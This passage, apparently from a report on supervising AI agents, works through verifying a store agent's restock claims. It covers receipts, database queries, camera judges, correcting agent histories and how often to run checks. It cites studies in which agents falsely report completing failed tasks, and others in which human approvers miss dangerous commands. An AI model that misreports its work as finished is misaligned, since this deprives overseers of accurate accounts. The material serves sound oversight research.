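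A receipt proves what the tool returned, but the tool can be wrong. If it returned "success" for a request that was only queued, the receipt is genuine and the agent's claim matches it. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes receipts with separate fields for whether a call ran and whether it succeeded. These fields distinguish a failed call from one that never ran, but a queued request would still pass both. A store could add a field for what the response proves, such as "request accepted", "worker booked" or "goods on shelf". Software could then reject any restocking report backed only by "request accepted".

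A tool can also correctly confirm a wrong action. If an agent orders the wrong size of battery, it still gets a genuine receipt for that order. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,074 runs in which agents filled in plans and declared them done. In 393 of them (37%), the agent had saved a wrong value and the tool had correctly confirmed saving it.

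Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that a claim and a log entry can each be valid even though the entry doesn't support the claim. For example, an agent might cite Monday's receipt for 50 packs as evidence for Tuesday's claim of 50 packs. Hu and colleagues tie each receipt to one exact claim, the steps that led to it and the version of the source that the agent saw. In a store, a simpler safeguard is to number each booking and let it support only one restock.

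### Querying the database

A database query can test whether the required state holds, regardless of what the tool returned. The query should check the booking system's database, which shows whether a worker has a job to do, because the inventory database would only return what the agent entered.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, distinguishes four stages that a word like "success" can cover: the system accepts a request, starts work on it, makes the change and sends a response. A fault can occur at any stage. If the agent sees the same response whether or not the system has made the change, better reasoning can't guarantee the right next step, because the agent lacks the necessary information.

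Wang tested the value of postcondition checks in simulated systems with deliberate faults, which made a tool report success when the required state did not hold, or failure when it did. The test used 144 matched pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same task, fault and model, but the agent could verify the actual state in only one of them. The share of runs with an incorrect final claim was 28 percentage points lower when the agent could verify the state (95% confidence interval 18 to 38), or 40 fewer incorrect claims in 144 runs.

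| Model | Reduction in incorrect final claims |
|---|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol could use the verification results too, but its reports were already cautious enough to avoid these errors without them. A cautious model therefore gains less from the check, although caution doesn't establish whether the batteries arrived. Verification helped more when the system completed only part of a task and the tool's response overstated it, such as when a tool books 30 packs but confirms 50. In 27 such pairs, verification reduced incorrect claims by 0.52. Every test included a fault, so these results show how much checks help when a tool's response is wrong, not how often that happens.

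A queued request would still be marked as pending right after the call, which is neither success nor failure. The software should keep querying the status until it changes or a deadline passes, and should not let the agent report the restock in the meantime.

Checking the state also reduces the risk of ordering twice after a lost response. Giving each order a permanent identifier adds another safeguard, because the system then treats a repeated request as the same order. In Wang's tests, tools with this kind of protection reduced duplicate actions by 57 percentage points when the response to a completed request went missing.

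The checking program can be wrong too. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents on delegated tasks, the code that checked the database wrongly rejected an estimated 2.1% of attempts before the developers corrected it. If 2% of restocks fail, a check with that error rate would raise about 21 false alarms per 1,000 restocks, compared with 20 real failures. After an alarm, someone should therefore check the shelf before reversing the entry.

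### Observing the physical result

Only evidence from the shelf, not the booking database, can show that the worker stayed at home. Someone has to interpret that evidence without relying on the agent's conclusion, which may be wrong. In robot tests by Bai and colleagues, Claude Code reported completion in 82.1% of its failed runs, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex did so in 70.9%. For 23 of the 30 tasks, the researchers had a model that had not taken part examine the last camera images from runs with false claims. It detected the failure in 70.2% of these runs for Claude Code and 80.9% for Codex.

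The agents had already received those images. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model with a fresh context. Codex made 92.1% of its false claims without looking again, and Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims that way. A store with a shelf camera could therefore send the picture to a separate copy of the model, without the agent's plan or report. This check would still miss some failures, since the judge missed 19% to 30% of them in these tests.

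Checking each movement helped much less. Bai and colleagues added checks for whether the robot had grasped or placed an object, and these agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. Agents claimed completion in 14 of 16 failed runs without the checks and in 13 of 16 with them. When the software also retried failed movements, agents claimed completion in 15 of 20 failed runs, and only 2 of 32 retries corrected a failed grasp. These samples are small, but they suggest that a check has to test the final result, such as whether 60 packs are on the right shelf.

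False claims were less common in another robot test, *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents could end a run by filling in a yes-or-no field for success. Three agents falsely claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. Runs that ended without any claim were counted separately. A store could use the same kind of field and treat a missing answer as an unconfirmed restock.

Software can also hold back a claim until the evidence supports it. *Gamma* (2026) describes a system that compares each claim by a robot's agents with recent camera images, then admits, defers, corrects or rejects it. In one example, the agent claimed that the robot had pressed a button, but the button was still visible in every image. The system deferred the claim and the robot tried again. Once the button disappeared under the gripper, the system admitted the claim.

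A store could likewise list the 50 packs as reported but unconfirmed until a shelf scale registers their weight. The reordering software should not count them as stock on hand. If it counts them as on order, the entry needs an expiry date, or packs that never arrive could prevent future orders.

### Repairing the record and repairing the world

Once a check finds only 10 packs, someone has to correct the inventory record and get the missing packs to the shelf. The agent's history needs correcting too, because it still shows a successful restock and the agent uses it to decide what to do next.

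Pakhomov and colleagues tested the effect of editing such a history. They froze 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, then had two other models continue from the same point. The wrong value was still in place each time, and only the history differed. The table shows how many of the next few unfinished or wrong entries the models got right.

| What the history contained | Entries right |
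|---|---:|
| The original error | 50% |
| The original error and a note without useful information | 51% |
| The original error and a truthful note with the correct value | 66% |
| A false entry showing that the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The false entry contained the correct value, but it did more harm than leaving the history alone. One likely reason is that it made the work look finished, so the models had less reason to go back. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss came from entries the edit didn't mention. The truthful note helped mainly with the entry it named. It also included a reminder that work remained, so the experiment can't separate the effect of honesty from that of the reminder.

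In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied both the history and the database. They froze 65 AppWorld tasks after an agent had changed some data, then either kept or removed the change. The history showed either a success or a failure message for that step. When the change was missing, the models completed 28% of tasks after a success message and 45% after a failure message. When the change was present, they completed 49% after a success message and 38% after a failure message. In both cases, they did better when the history matched the database.

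A false failure message can lead an agent to repeat a step that has already worked. In the 40 tasks where the step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. In a store, such a repeat could mean a second delivery of 50 packs.

After the false restock, the manager should set the inventory record to 10 and leave the agent's original entry in place, with a note that the shelf holds 10 packs and the delivery never came. If the manager instead changed the history to show a completed restock, expecting someone to bring the packs later, the agent might never book another worker. Correcting the record lets the reordering software work again, but the shelf stays understocked until someone brings the packs.

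## How often to reconcile, given the cost of errors

The best interval between checks depends on the cost of a check, how often false records arise and how much harm each one does before someone finds it. A store that looks at the shelf after every restock its agent reports might spend more on labor than the errors would cost. Checking only twice a year would save labor but could let a false record stand for months.

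### The square-root rule

Suppose a check costs *c* and reveals every false record in the store. False records arise at random, *r* of them per day on average, and each costs *h* per day until a check finds it. If the store checks every *T* days, it spends *c*/*T* per day on checks. A false record waits *T*/2 days on average for the next check and so costs *hT*/2. With *r* new ones each day:

cost per day = *c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

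A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*))

Suppose *c* is $20, for an hour of an employee's time, and the agent creates one false record a day. Suppose also that *h* is $10, which is what the store in the battery example loses each day if it misses 10 sales at a profit of $1 each. The table shows the best interval for these figures and for two variations.

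| Case | False records per day | Harm per record per day | Best interval | Total cost per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 1 | $10 | 2 days | $20 |
| Ten times the actions | 10 | $10 | about 15 hours | $63 |
| A hundred times the daily harm | 1 | $1,000 | about 5 hours | $200 |

If the agent takes ten times as many actions at the same error rate, it produces ten times as many false records. The store then has to check only about three times as often, because each check finds more errors. This assumes a check still costs $20, although the employee may have more shelves to visit.

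The earlier estimate for an agent that handles 20 restocks a day was one false report every five days. At that rate, the best interval between reconciliations is about four and a half days, and the total cost is $9 a day. If the store found these errors only in half-yearly counts, it would lose about $180 a day on average.

The rule works even with rough estimates. Because it takes a square root, an estimate of *r* that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two. In the starting case, that would mean checking every day or every four days instead of every two, which raises the cost from $20 to $25 a day. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) also gives a schedule that limits the worst-case cost when nobody knows how likely a failure is.

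Engineers use the same rule for equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as a hospital's backup generator. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* (2005), derives the rule and notes that it has the same form as a classic formula for how often to reorder stock, with the cost of placing an order in place of the cost of a check and the cost of holding stock in place of the harm.

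A generator that has already failed can't fail again before someone repairs it. The interval that minimizes the expected cost up to the discovery of the failure therefore satisfies a slightly different equation:

*e*^(*rT*) − (1 + *rT*) = *rc*/*h*

For one failure every 100 days, with the same costs of $20 and $10, this gives 19.4 days, while the square-root rule gives 20. The difference grows as failures become more frequent relative to checks.

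The square-root rule applies when false records affect different products, so that their costs add up. If an agent keeps making false reports about the same product, a second false report doesn't increase the daily loss once the shelf is empty and ordering has stopped. If the agent files one every day, a $20 check keeps the record correct for only a day on average, which saves at most $10. No schedule of checks is worthwhile in that case, and the store should stop the agent from restocking the product.

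### When the harm does not grow steadily

Some errors do more damage each day than the day before, because other decisions come to depend on them. Suppose a store's website accepts one order a day for a product that isn't there, and the store pays each waiting customer $20 a day in compensation. After *t* days, about *t* customers are waiting, and the store has paid about 10*t*² dollars in total. That is $10 after one day and $1,000 after ten days. In the starting case, the error also cost $10 after one day, but only $100 after ten.

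If the harm is *kt*², the average harm per error is *kT*²/3, because the average of *t*² between 0 and *T* is *T*²/3. The cost per day is then *c*/*T* + *rkT*²/3, which is lowest at:

*T* = ∛(3*c*/(2*rk*))

With *c* = $20, *r* = 1 and *k* = 10, the best interval is about 35 hours. It falls to about 16 hours if there are ten times as many actions, and to between 7 and 8 hours if the harm is a hundred times as great. The interval changes less than it would under the square-root rule because even a small cut in the interval prevents a lot of harm.

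Checking too late now costs more than checking too early. Doubling the best interval raises the cost by 67%, while halving it raises the cost by 42%. A store that isn't sure how fast the harm grows should therefore choose the shorter of two plausible intervals.

Other errors do no harm at first. After a false restock, the store can keep selling its old stock, so it loses nothing until the shelf is empty. If the old stock always lasts *d* days and the harm then grows steadily, the best interval is:

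*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*) + *d*²)

With no old stock, the interval between checks is two days, as in the starting case. With 20 days of old stock, it is just over 20 days, so the store can wait until the shelf is about to run out. Fast-selling products need more frequent checks partly because their old stock runs out sooner.

An error may also become apparent without a check. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* analyzes equipment that shows symptoms some time after it fails, and describes an algorithm for finding the best inspection schedule when the time to failure and the delay before symptoms are both random. If the delay is the same for every error, scheduled checks cost more than they save when it is shorter than the interval from the square-root rule, and the interval stays the same when it is longer. In the starting case, software that reliably catches a false restock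 after one day without sales would make the check every two days unnecessary for fast-selling products.

### Harm that a later check cannot undo

Suppose an agent falsely reports that a worker has removed recalled baby formula from the shelf. A customer could buy a can within the hour. A check the next day would correct the record and might prevent further sales, but it couldn't undo that sale. When all the harm from an error happens at once, checking more often afterward doesn't reduce it.

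The check must then come before the next step that depends on the claim. The store could block the formula at the checkout until someone other than the agent has confirmed that the shelf is clear. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues for checks before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, since a check after a payment or a change to a record comes too late. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends placing human decision points according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

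Computer scientists face a similar problem in long calculations. A program regularly saves its state so that it can resume from there after a failure. But a silent error changes the results without warning, and if the program then saves the wrong results, returning to that saved state doesn't remove the error.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) proposes a repeating schedule in which a verification always comes right before the last save of each cycle, so the program never has to go back further than the end of the previous cycle. Within a cycle, the program may verify more often than it saves, or the reverse, depending on how long each takes. A store also has moments after which other people rely on its figures, such as paying a supplier or closing the monthly accounts. Checking deliveries just before these moments prevents more harm than checking just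 after.

If an agent can repeat its work, the loss from an error is the cost of doing the work again. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers an agent that carries out *n* steps and checks its work after every *k* of them. Each step goes wrong with probability *ε*, and a check costs as much as *c*ᵥ steps. If a check finds an error, the agent repeats the whole block of *k* steps. The expected cost, measured in steps, is:

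(*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*ᵥ)(1 − *ε*)^(−*k*)

Suppose an agent checks its work every *k* steps and repeats the whole block if it finds an error. If the chance *ε* of an error at each step is small, the agent does the least work per completed step when *k* is near √(*c*ᵥ/*ε*), where *c*ᵥ is the work of one check, measured in steps. If a check takes as much work as four steps and 1% of steps go wrong, the agent should check about every 20 steps. The formula lacks the factor of 2 used for inventory records because an error anywhere in the block means repeating all of it, whereas a false inventory record does harm for only half an interval on average. The calculation assumes that the agent can undo a block, so it suits an agent that edits a file and can restore the earlier version, but not one that has sent a payment it may be unable to reverse.

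### Choosing which actions to check

So far we have assumed that a check costs the same however many claims it covers. If someone has to examine each claim separately, checking less often doesn't reduce that work. An agent that makes 20 claims a day leaves 100 to examine after five days, which is still 20 a day. The store can reduce this work only by leaving some claims unexamined.

It should check a claim when:

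chance that the claim is false × loss that the check avoids > cost of the check

Suppose a false restock record stops orders for a product that would otherwise earn $10 a day, and the next count is 90 days away on average. Finding the error now avoids a loss of about $900. If 1% of the agent's claims are false, checking a claim is worth $9 on average, so the store should do it only if the check costs less than that.

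Other evidence can change this decision. In the earlier light bulb example, a missing dock scan raised the chance of a false claim from 1% to 17%, which would make a check worth $153. If a scan is present, the chance falls to about 0.01%, and a check would be worth 9 cents.

The avoided loss also depends on the store's other checks. If an employee already visits every shelf every two days, a false record lasts only a day on average and costs $10. An extra check of a claim with a 1% chance of being false is then worth 10 cents. A store that estimates the benefit of each kind of check separately and adds the results will overestimate their combined value.

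*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) includes a cost formula for an agent that can pass decisions to a person. Each decision costs *c*_A if the agent makes it alone and *c*_H if it passes it on, and each mistake in an unchecked decision adds a penalty *λ*. If passing on one decision doesn't affect the later ones, the total is lowest when the agent passes on exactly those for which:

chance of a mistake × *λ* > *c*_H − *c*_A

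This is the same rule, except that it penalizes every mistake equally. A store would need a separate penalty for each kind of action, because ordering the wrong size of battery does far less harm than recording a safety inspection that never happened.

**To be worthwhile, a check also has to be able to change the decision.** *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes an agent that can act on stored information, decline to act or pay for verification first. Suppose a customer wants 50 packs of batteries today and the agent reports they have arrived, but there's a 10% chance they haven't. Promising packs that aren't there would cost the store $500, and turning down the order would cost it $40 in lost profit. Without a check, the store should turn down the order, because promising the packs has an expected cost of $50 (10% of $500), which is more than $40.

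Suppose a check confirms every true claim but also one in five false ones. A confirmed claim then has only about a 2% chance of being false. The expected loss from accepting the order falls to about $11, so the store should accept it. This option makes the check worth up to about $27.

If a false promise would cost $2,000, however, the expected loss after a confirmation would still be about $43. The store should turn down the order whatever the result, so the check is worth nothing. The check is also worth nothing if a false promise would cost only $30, because accepting the order is cheaper than turning it down even if the packs are missing.

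A perfect check would be worth up to $36 in both the first case and the $2,000 case, because it has a 90% chance of saving the $40 profit. For actions that could do great harm, a cheap but unreliable check may therefore be useless even if a more reliable one is worth its higher price.

Checking more claims can also make each check worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers with limited attention and finds that asking them to approve more of an agent's actions can make the outcome less safe. Its results come from that model, not from tests with people. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes 200 claims a day. A manager who reviews all of them catches 30% of the false ones, but one who reviews only the 20 most suspicious catches 90% of the false ones in that group. If those 20 include 80% of all the false claims, the second manager catches 72% of the day's false claims.

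### Checks that miss errors

Suppose each check misses a false record with probability *b*, independently of earlier checks. The error then stands for half an interval until the first check, plus *b*/(1 − *b*) further intervals on average. The best interval becomes:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*)) × √((1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*))

Kaio and Osaki (1988) reached the same result in *Inspection policies*. In the starting case, if each check misses 20% of errors, the best interval between checks falls from 48 hours to about 39, and the total cost rises from $20 to about $24 a day. If each check misses half, the interval falls to 28 hours and the cost rises to $35. False alarms lengthen the interval, because the time employees spend investigating them adds to the cost of each check.

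Strictly, the first interval should be longer than the others, because the system is known to work at the start, but a later check that finds nothing may have missed a failure. In one of Kaio and Osaki's examples, each check has a 10% chance of missing a failure and there are no false alarms. The best schedule has its first check after 15.1 units of time and later ones 13.4 units apart.

An exactly optimal schedule of checks seldom saves much over a simple one. Kaio and Osaki compared three simple schedules with the optimal one, for perfect checks of equipment that fails more often as it ages, and each cost less than 0.5% more than the optimal schedule. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for checks that take time and can miss failures.

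A larger problem is that a check may miss the same errors every time. Following the formula would then mean checking more often, which wouldn't help. For example, a store won't find out that a worker stayed at home, however often it queries its booking database.

A store can schedule two kinds of check separately. Suppose reviewing the results of a database query costs $1 and reveals 60% of false records, while the other 40% require a $20 visit to the shelves. Applying the square-root rule to each group gives a query about every 14 hours and a visit about every three days. Together they cost about $16 a day, compared with $20 for visits alone.

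Repeating a check helps when mistakes are independent. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* shows that each further independent check multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor, which is the share of wrong results that pass divided by the share of right results that pass. In the earlier calculation, one check as accurate as agents' own tests reduced the share of false claims from 2% to about 0.9%. A second, independent check would reduce it to about 0.4%.

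### Models of inventory counts

Inventory researchers have studied how often to count since at least the 1970s. Some of their models set a limit on errors instead of assigning them a cost. *Inventory Systems with Imperfect Asset Information* (Iglehart and Morey, 1972) looks for the cheapest combination of counts and extra stock that keeps the probability of a "warehouse denial" below a chosen level. A denial occurs when the record shows enough stock for an order but workers can't find it. According to Kang and Gershwin, the model assumes that existing safety stock covers only variations in demand and delivery time, so covering record errors requires more stock or more counts.

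*Optimal Timing of Account Audits in Internal Control* (Morey and Dittman, 1986) gives formulas for how often a company must audit an account to keep the accumulated error within a tolerance, with a chosen probability. The formulas need estimates of how errors build up, but they don't assume a particular distribution of errors. They also allow for errors that remain after an audit. This matters in a store because if stock counts regularly leave errors larger than the tolerance, counting more often can't meet the target.

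A limit can require much more checking than the square-root rule when errors are rare but large. Suppose a single false restock exceeds the tolerance, and the store accepts a 5% chance of one between checks. If false restocks occur once in 100 days, the store has to check about every five days. If the agent takes ten times as many actions, the store has to check ten times as often, about every half day, while the square-root rule would require only about three times as many checks. A limit may still be better for errors whose cost is hard to estimate, such as missing stock of an essential medicine.

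*Inspection and Replenishment Policies for Systems with Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (Kök and Shang, 2007) treats counting and ordering as a joint decision for one product at one location. Random errors change the stock in every period, and nobody sees them until a count. At the start of each period, the manager decides whether to count and how much to order.

They found that a simple rule was nearly optimal. The manager counts if the recorded stock is at or below a threshold that depends on the time since the last count. Otherwise, the manager orders without counting, and orders more as the record becomes less certain. When costs and demand were stable, the counts came at almost fixed intervals.

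Those intervals come close to the square-root rule. When a count cost eight times as much, the average interval grew from 5.6 to 16.5 periods, a factor of 2.9, and the square root of 8 is 2.8. This is probably because the extra cost caused by uncertain stock grows almost steadily with time in the model, at least while errors are small compared with the variation in demand.

The interval between reconciliations shortened from 13.6 to 8.5 periods when the typical error doubled. It grew from 5.5 to 8.8 periods when demand varied more and the errors stayed the same. A store with unpredictable demand already holds a lot of safety stock, which also protects it against record errors.

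Kök and Shang compared several policies in 72 simulated cases. The table shows how much more each policy cost, on average, than running the same system without record errors.

| Policy | Extra cost |
|---|---:|
| Best possible policy | 6.3% |
| Best fixed interval, orders adjusted for uncertainty | 6.8% |
| Best fixed interval, orders not adjusted | 8.1% |
| No counts, orders adjusted for uncertainty | 12.2% |
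| No counts, orders not adjusted | 21.5% |
| Worst fixed interval, orders adjusted for uncertainty | 49.3% |
| A count in every period | 78.5% |

A well-chosen fixed interval is almost as good as the best possible policy, but counting in every period costs far more than never counting. That last result would not hold for an agent's false restocks, because the model assumes that errors average zero, deliveries arrive at once and customers wait when the shelf is empty. With false restocks and lost sales, a store that never counted could stop selling the product altogether. Kök and Shang say their analysis doesn't cover lost sales.

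They also point out that if a stockout reveals the true stock, it acts as a free count, so a manager can gain by ordering slightly less and letting the shelf run out now and then.

**Simulated stores.** *Quantifying the Costs of Cycle Counting in a Two-Echelon Supply Chain* (Gumrukcu, Rossetti and Buyurgan, 2008) includes more features of retail. It simulates a store, its distribution center and a supplier, with 12 types of item, theft, delivery errors and lost sales. The store made scheduled counts, but it also noted when a customer found an item listed as out of stock or couldn't find one listed as in stock. Once it had noted enough of these items, it counted them together to save labor.

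In the simulation, well-planned counts made records more accurate and saved the whole supply chain a significant amount of money. Part of the benefit comes from assuming that employees learn from counts, so that losses become 15% to 20% less frequent each time the number of counts doubles (the paper's stated learning rate and its formula differ slightly). An agent that repeats its mistakes after each correction wouldn't provide that part of the benefit. The simulation also assumes that the distribution center's records are perfect, although field studies have found errors there.

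A store that wants to count each product every 20 days can count a twentieth of its products daily or all of them on one day. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy: Optimal Inspection and Labor Effects*, another version of their study of store labor, Chuang and Oliva model both approaches with counters who make mistakes. They don't claim in the abstract that either approach is generally cheaper.

In the simple model, an error goes undetected for 10 days on average whether the store counts some of its products each day or all of them every 20 days, so the choice depends on the cost of counting. If each session has a fixed cost, such as closing the store or bringing in a contractor, one large count is cheaper because the store pays that cost only once every 20 days. Daily counts would reveal sooner that an agent has started to misreport many products at once.

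To use any of these formulas, a store has to know how quickly its records become inaccurate. Chuang, Oliva and Kumar (2022), in *Group‐level information decay and inventory inspection*, used a retailer's past corrections to estimate this rate for groups of products. They also estimated costs that the retailer couldn't observe directly. Their inspection policy did better than both the retailer's own routine and an established industry benchmark. For an agent, the corresponding data would be the false claims found in earlier checks, grouped by a category such as supplier or type of action.

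DeHoratius and colleagues caution that models of when to count stock rest on assumptions that may not hold in stores, and they consider the best trigger for a count an empirical question. They also criticize fixed schedules for ignoring new sales and delivery data, which may give a reason to check a shelf early.

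## Adjusting checks to autonomy and track record

An agent has more autonomy when it takes more actions, or more consequential ones, before a person looks at the result. These two changes affect the best interval between checks differently. An agent that handles twice as many deliveries will file more false reports, while one that is also allowed to sign contracts will file false reports that do more damage.

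### The parts of autonomy

| Part | How a store could measure it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | Restocks, orders and payments in the tool log | More false records per day |
| Length of unsupervised work | Hours until a person next looks at the result | Longer time undetected |
| Reversibility | Share of actions the store can't undo | Harm that a later check can't repair |
| Reliance on a claim | Later orders, promises and payments that use it | Harm that grows faster each day |
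| Chance that someone else notices | Share of past errors that staff, customers or suppliers reported | Shorter time undetected |

Counting every tool call would exaggerate how much an agent does. Wang and colleagues note that a run can be long in turns, tool calls, time or changes to the outside world. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" took 98 actions in 22 minutes but made only two outside changes: the new account name and the message to the wrong colleague. A store should count bookings, orders and payments rather than searches. A long log can also be a sign of trouble, because an agent that keeps failing may need 80 operations for a task that should take 20.

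The longer an agent works unsupervised, the longer an error can go uncorrected. The square-root rule assumes that errors last, on average, for half the interval between checks. But in Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the first error typically came 18% of the way through, so it would have lasted for the remaining 82% if someone had checked only at the end. For a long job, such as moving a whole department to new shelves, a check on the first day may be more useful than one in the middle.

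Reversing an agent's error often takes more than restoring the agent to its state just before the error. Restoration would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In another 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

Most of what agents do today can be undone. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions, few enough for a person to check beforehand. The share is probably higher for an agent that runs a store, because about half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

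The same study shows why a single autonomy score would mislead. On scales from 1 to 10, agents that moved reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk but only 2.9 for autonomy. Agents that traded cryptocurrency averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. (Some of these actions may have been simulations, which Anthropic couldn't always tell from real ones.)

Whether anyone else would notice a missed task depends on the task. When the Stockholm café's agent failed to order bread, the baristas noticed that morning. Nobody at the vending machine company would have happened to notice that a safety inspection hadn't taken place.

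### When autonomy doubles

Under the square-root rule, the best frequency of checks for a given cost per check is proportional to √(*rh*), where *r* is the number of false records per day and *h* is the harm each one does per day. If the agent takes twice as many actions and nothing else changes, *r* doubles and the store should check √2, or about 1.4, times as often. If each false record also does twice the harm, *rh* quadruples and the store should check twice as often.

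The table starts from the agent that handles 20 restocks a day and files one false report every five days. A check of the whole store costs $20.

| Case | False records per day | Harm per record per day | Best interval | Cost of checks and errors per day | Cost per restock |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 restocks a day | 0.2 | $10 | 4.5 days | $9 | 45¢ |
| 40 restocks a day | 0.4 | $10 | 3.2 days | $13 | 32¢ |
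| Also twice the harm per error | 0.4 | $20 | 2.2 days | $18 | 45¢ |
| Also twice the share of false claims | 0.8 | $20 | 1.6 days | $25 | 63¢ |

When an agent does more restocks of the same kind, each one needs less supervision, because one check covers them all. That reduction disappears if the harm per error doubles too. The last row shows a realistic danger, since a store that trusts its agent may give it harder jobs, and it fails at those more often.

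If harm accelerates, as it can when a website takes orders for goods that aren't there, the interval between checks follows a cube root instead. The store should then check about 1.3 times as often when the number of actions doubles, and 1.6 times as often when the harm doubles as well.

### How long agents work alone

Agents can do much longer tasks than they could a year ago. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

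A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire without background knowledge could do in two hours. Running a store, by contrast, depends on a lot of information that nobody has written down.

In practice, people give agents less freedom than these figures suggest. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked each time before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. At the time, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours.

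As users gain experience with Claude Code, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. New users let it act without approving anything in about 20% of their sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) adds that one instruction from an expert in the task leads to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice.

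Stepping in works only if the person can see that something is wrong. A programmer sees a failed test on the screen, but a manager at home who reads "50 packs restocked" sees nothing unusual. If managers loosen their supervision of a store agent in the same way, they need evidence from the shelf to know when to interrupt.

The agent's own questions can't fill that gap. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but an agent that wrongly believes the batteries have arrived has no reason to ask about them.

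People also supervise agents less on complex tasks, where supervision might matter more. Humans had some involvement in 87% of the tool calls that customers' agents made on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### Whether to check every action

Close supervision can cancel the benefit of delegating. If a worker spends 15 minutes, at a cost of $5, confirming each restock as it happens, confirming 20 restocks a day costs $100. The best schedule of checks costs $9 a day, including the harm from errors found late.

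Requiring constant approval can also be poor supervision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

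The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline over time. The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

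The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a real user would. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if people let it run. Its data from real use show the same pattern, though. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

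Checking every action by machine therefore answers the objection. Anthropic's check adds only a few tokens, the units of text that models process, to each tool call, but it judges whether a command is dangerous, not whether its result is real. For a restock, the equivalent is a shelf scale or a program that matches each claim with a dock scan, which costs little per claim once the equipment is in place. Where no such evidence exists, the store still has to decide which claims to check in person and pay someone to do it.

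### What a clean record proves

A long run of true reports seems a good reason to check less. How good depends on how many random checks the store has made. If a share *p* of claims is false, then:

chance that *n* random checks find no false claim = (1 − *p*)^*n*

The store has a 95% chance of seeing at least one false claim once this falls to 5%.

| Share of claims that are false | Checks needed | Time needed at 20 checks a day |
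|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 3 days |
| 1% | 299 | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4 years |

The number is close to 3/*p*. After *n* checks that find no false claims, the store can be about 95% confident that the false share is below 3/*n*. If the checks find one false claim, the store needs 473 checks in total, instead of 299, to support a limit of 1%. If each check misses a fifth of false claims, the store needs 373 checks that find none to support the same limit.

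How far a store can then cut back depends on the stakes. With 3/*n* as a cautious estimate of the chance that a claim is false, checking every claim stops being worth its cost when:

*n* > 3 × avoided loss / cost of a check

If an undetected false battery restock costs $900 and a check costs $5, a store that relies on a cautious upper limit for the rate of false restocks can stop checking after 540 clean checks, or 27 days at 20 a day. A store that uses its best estimate of the rate instead could stop after about 180, assuming it began by treating every possible rate as equally likely.

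Suppose the agent reports that a worker has removed recalled baby formula, and a false report could cost $1 million. If each check costs $20, the cautious rule requires 150,000 clean checks. No store will ever collect that many recall reports, so stores should keep checking every one. A good record on batteries doesn't help, because removing recalled goods is a different task that can fail in different ways.

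### Dodge's sampling plan

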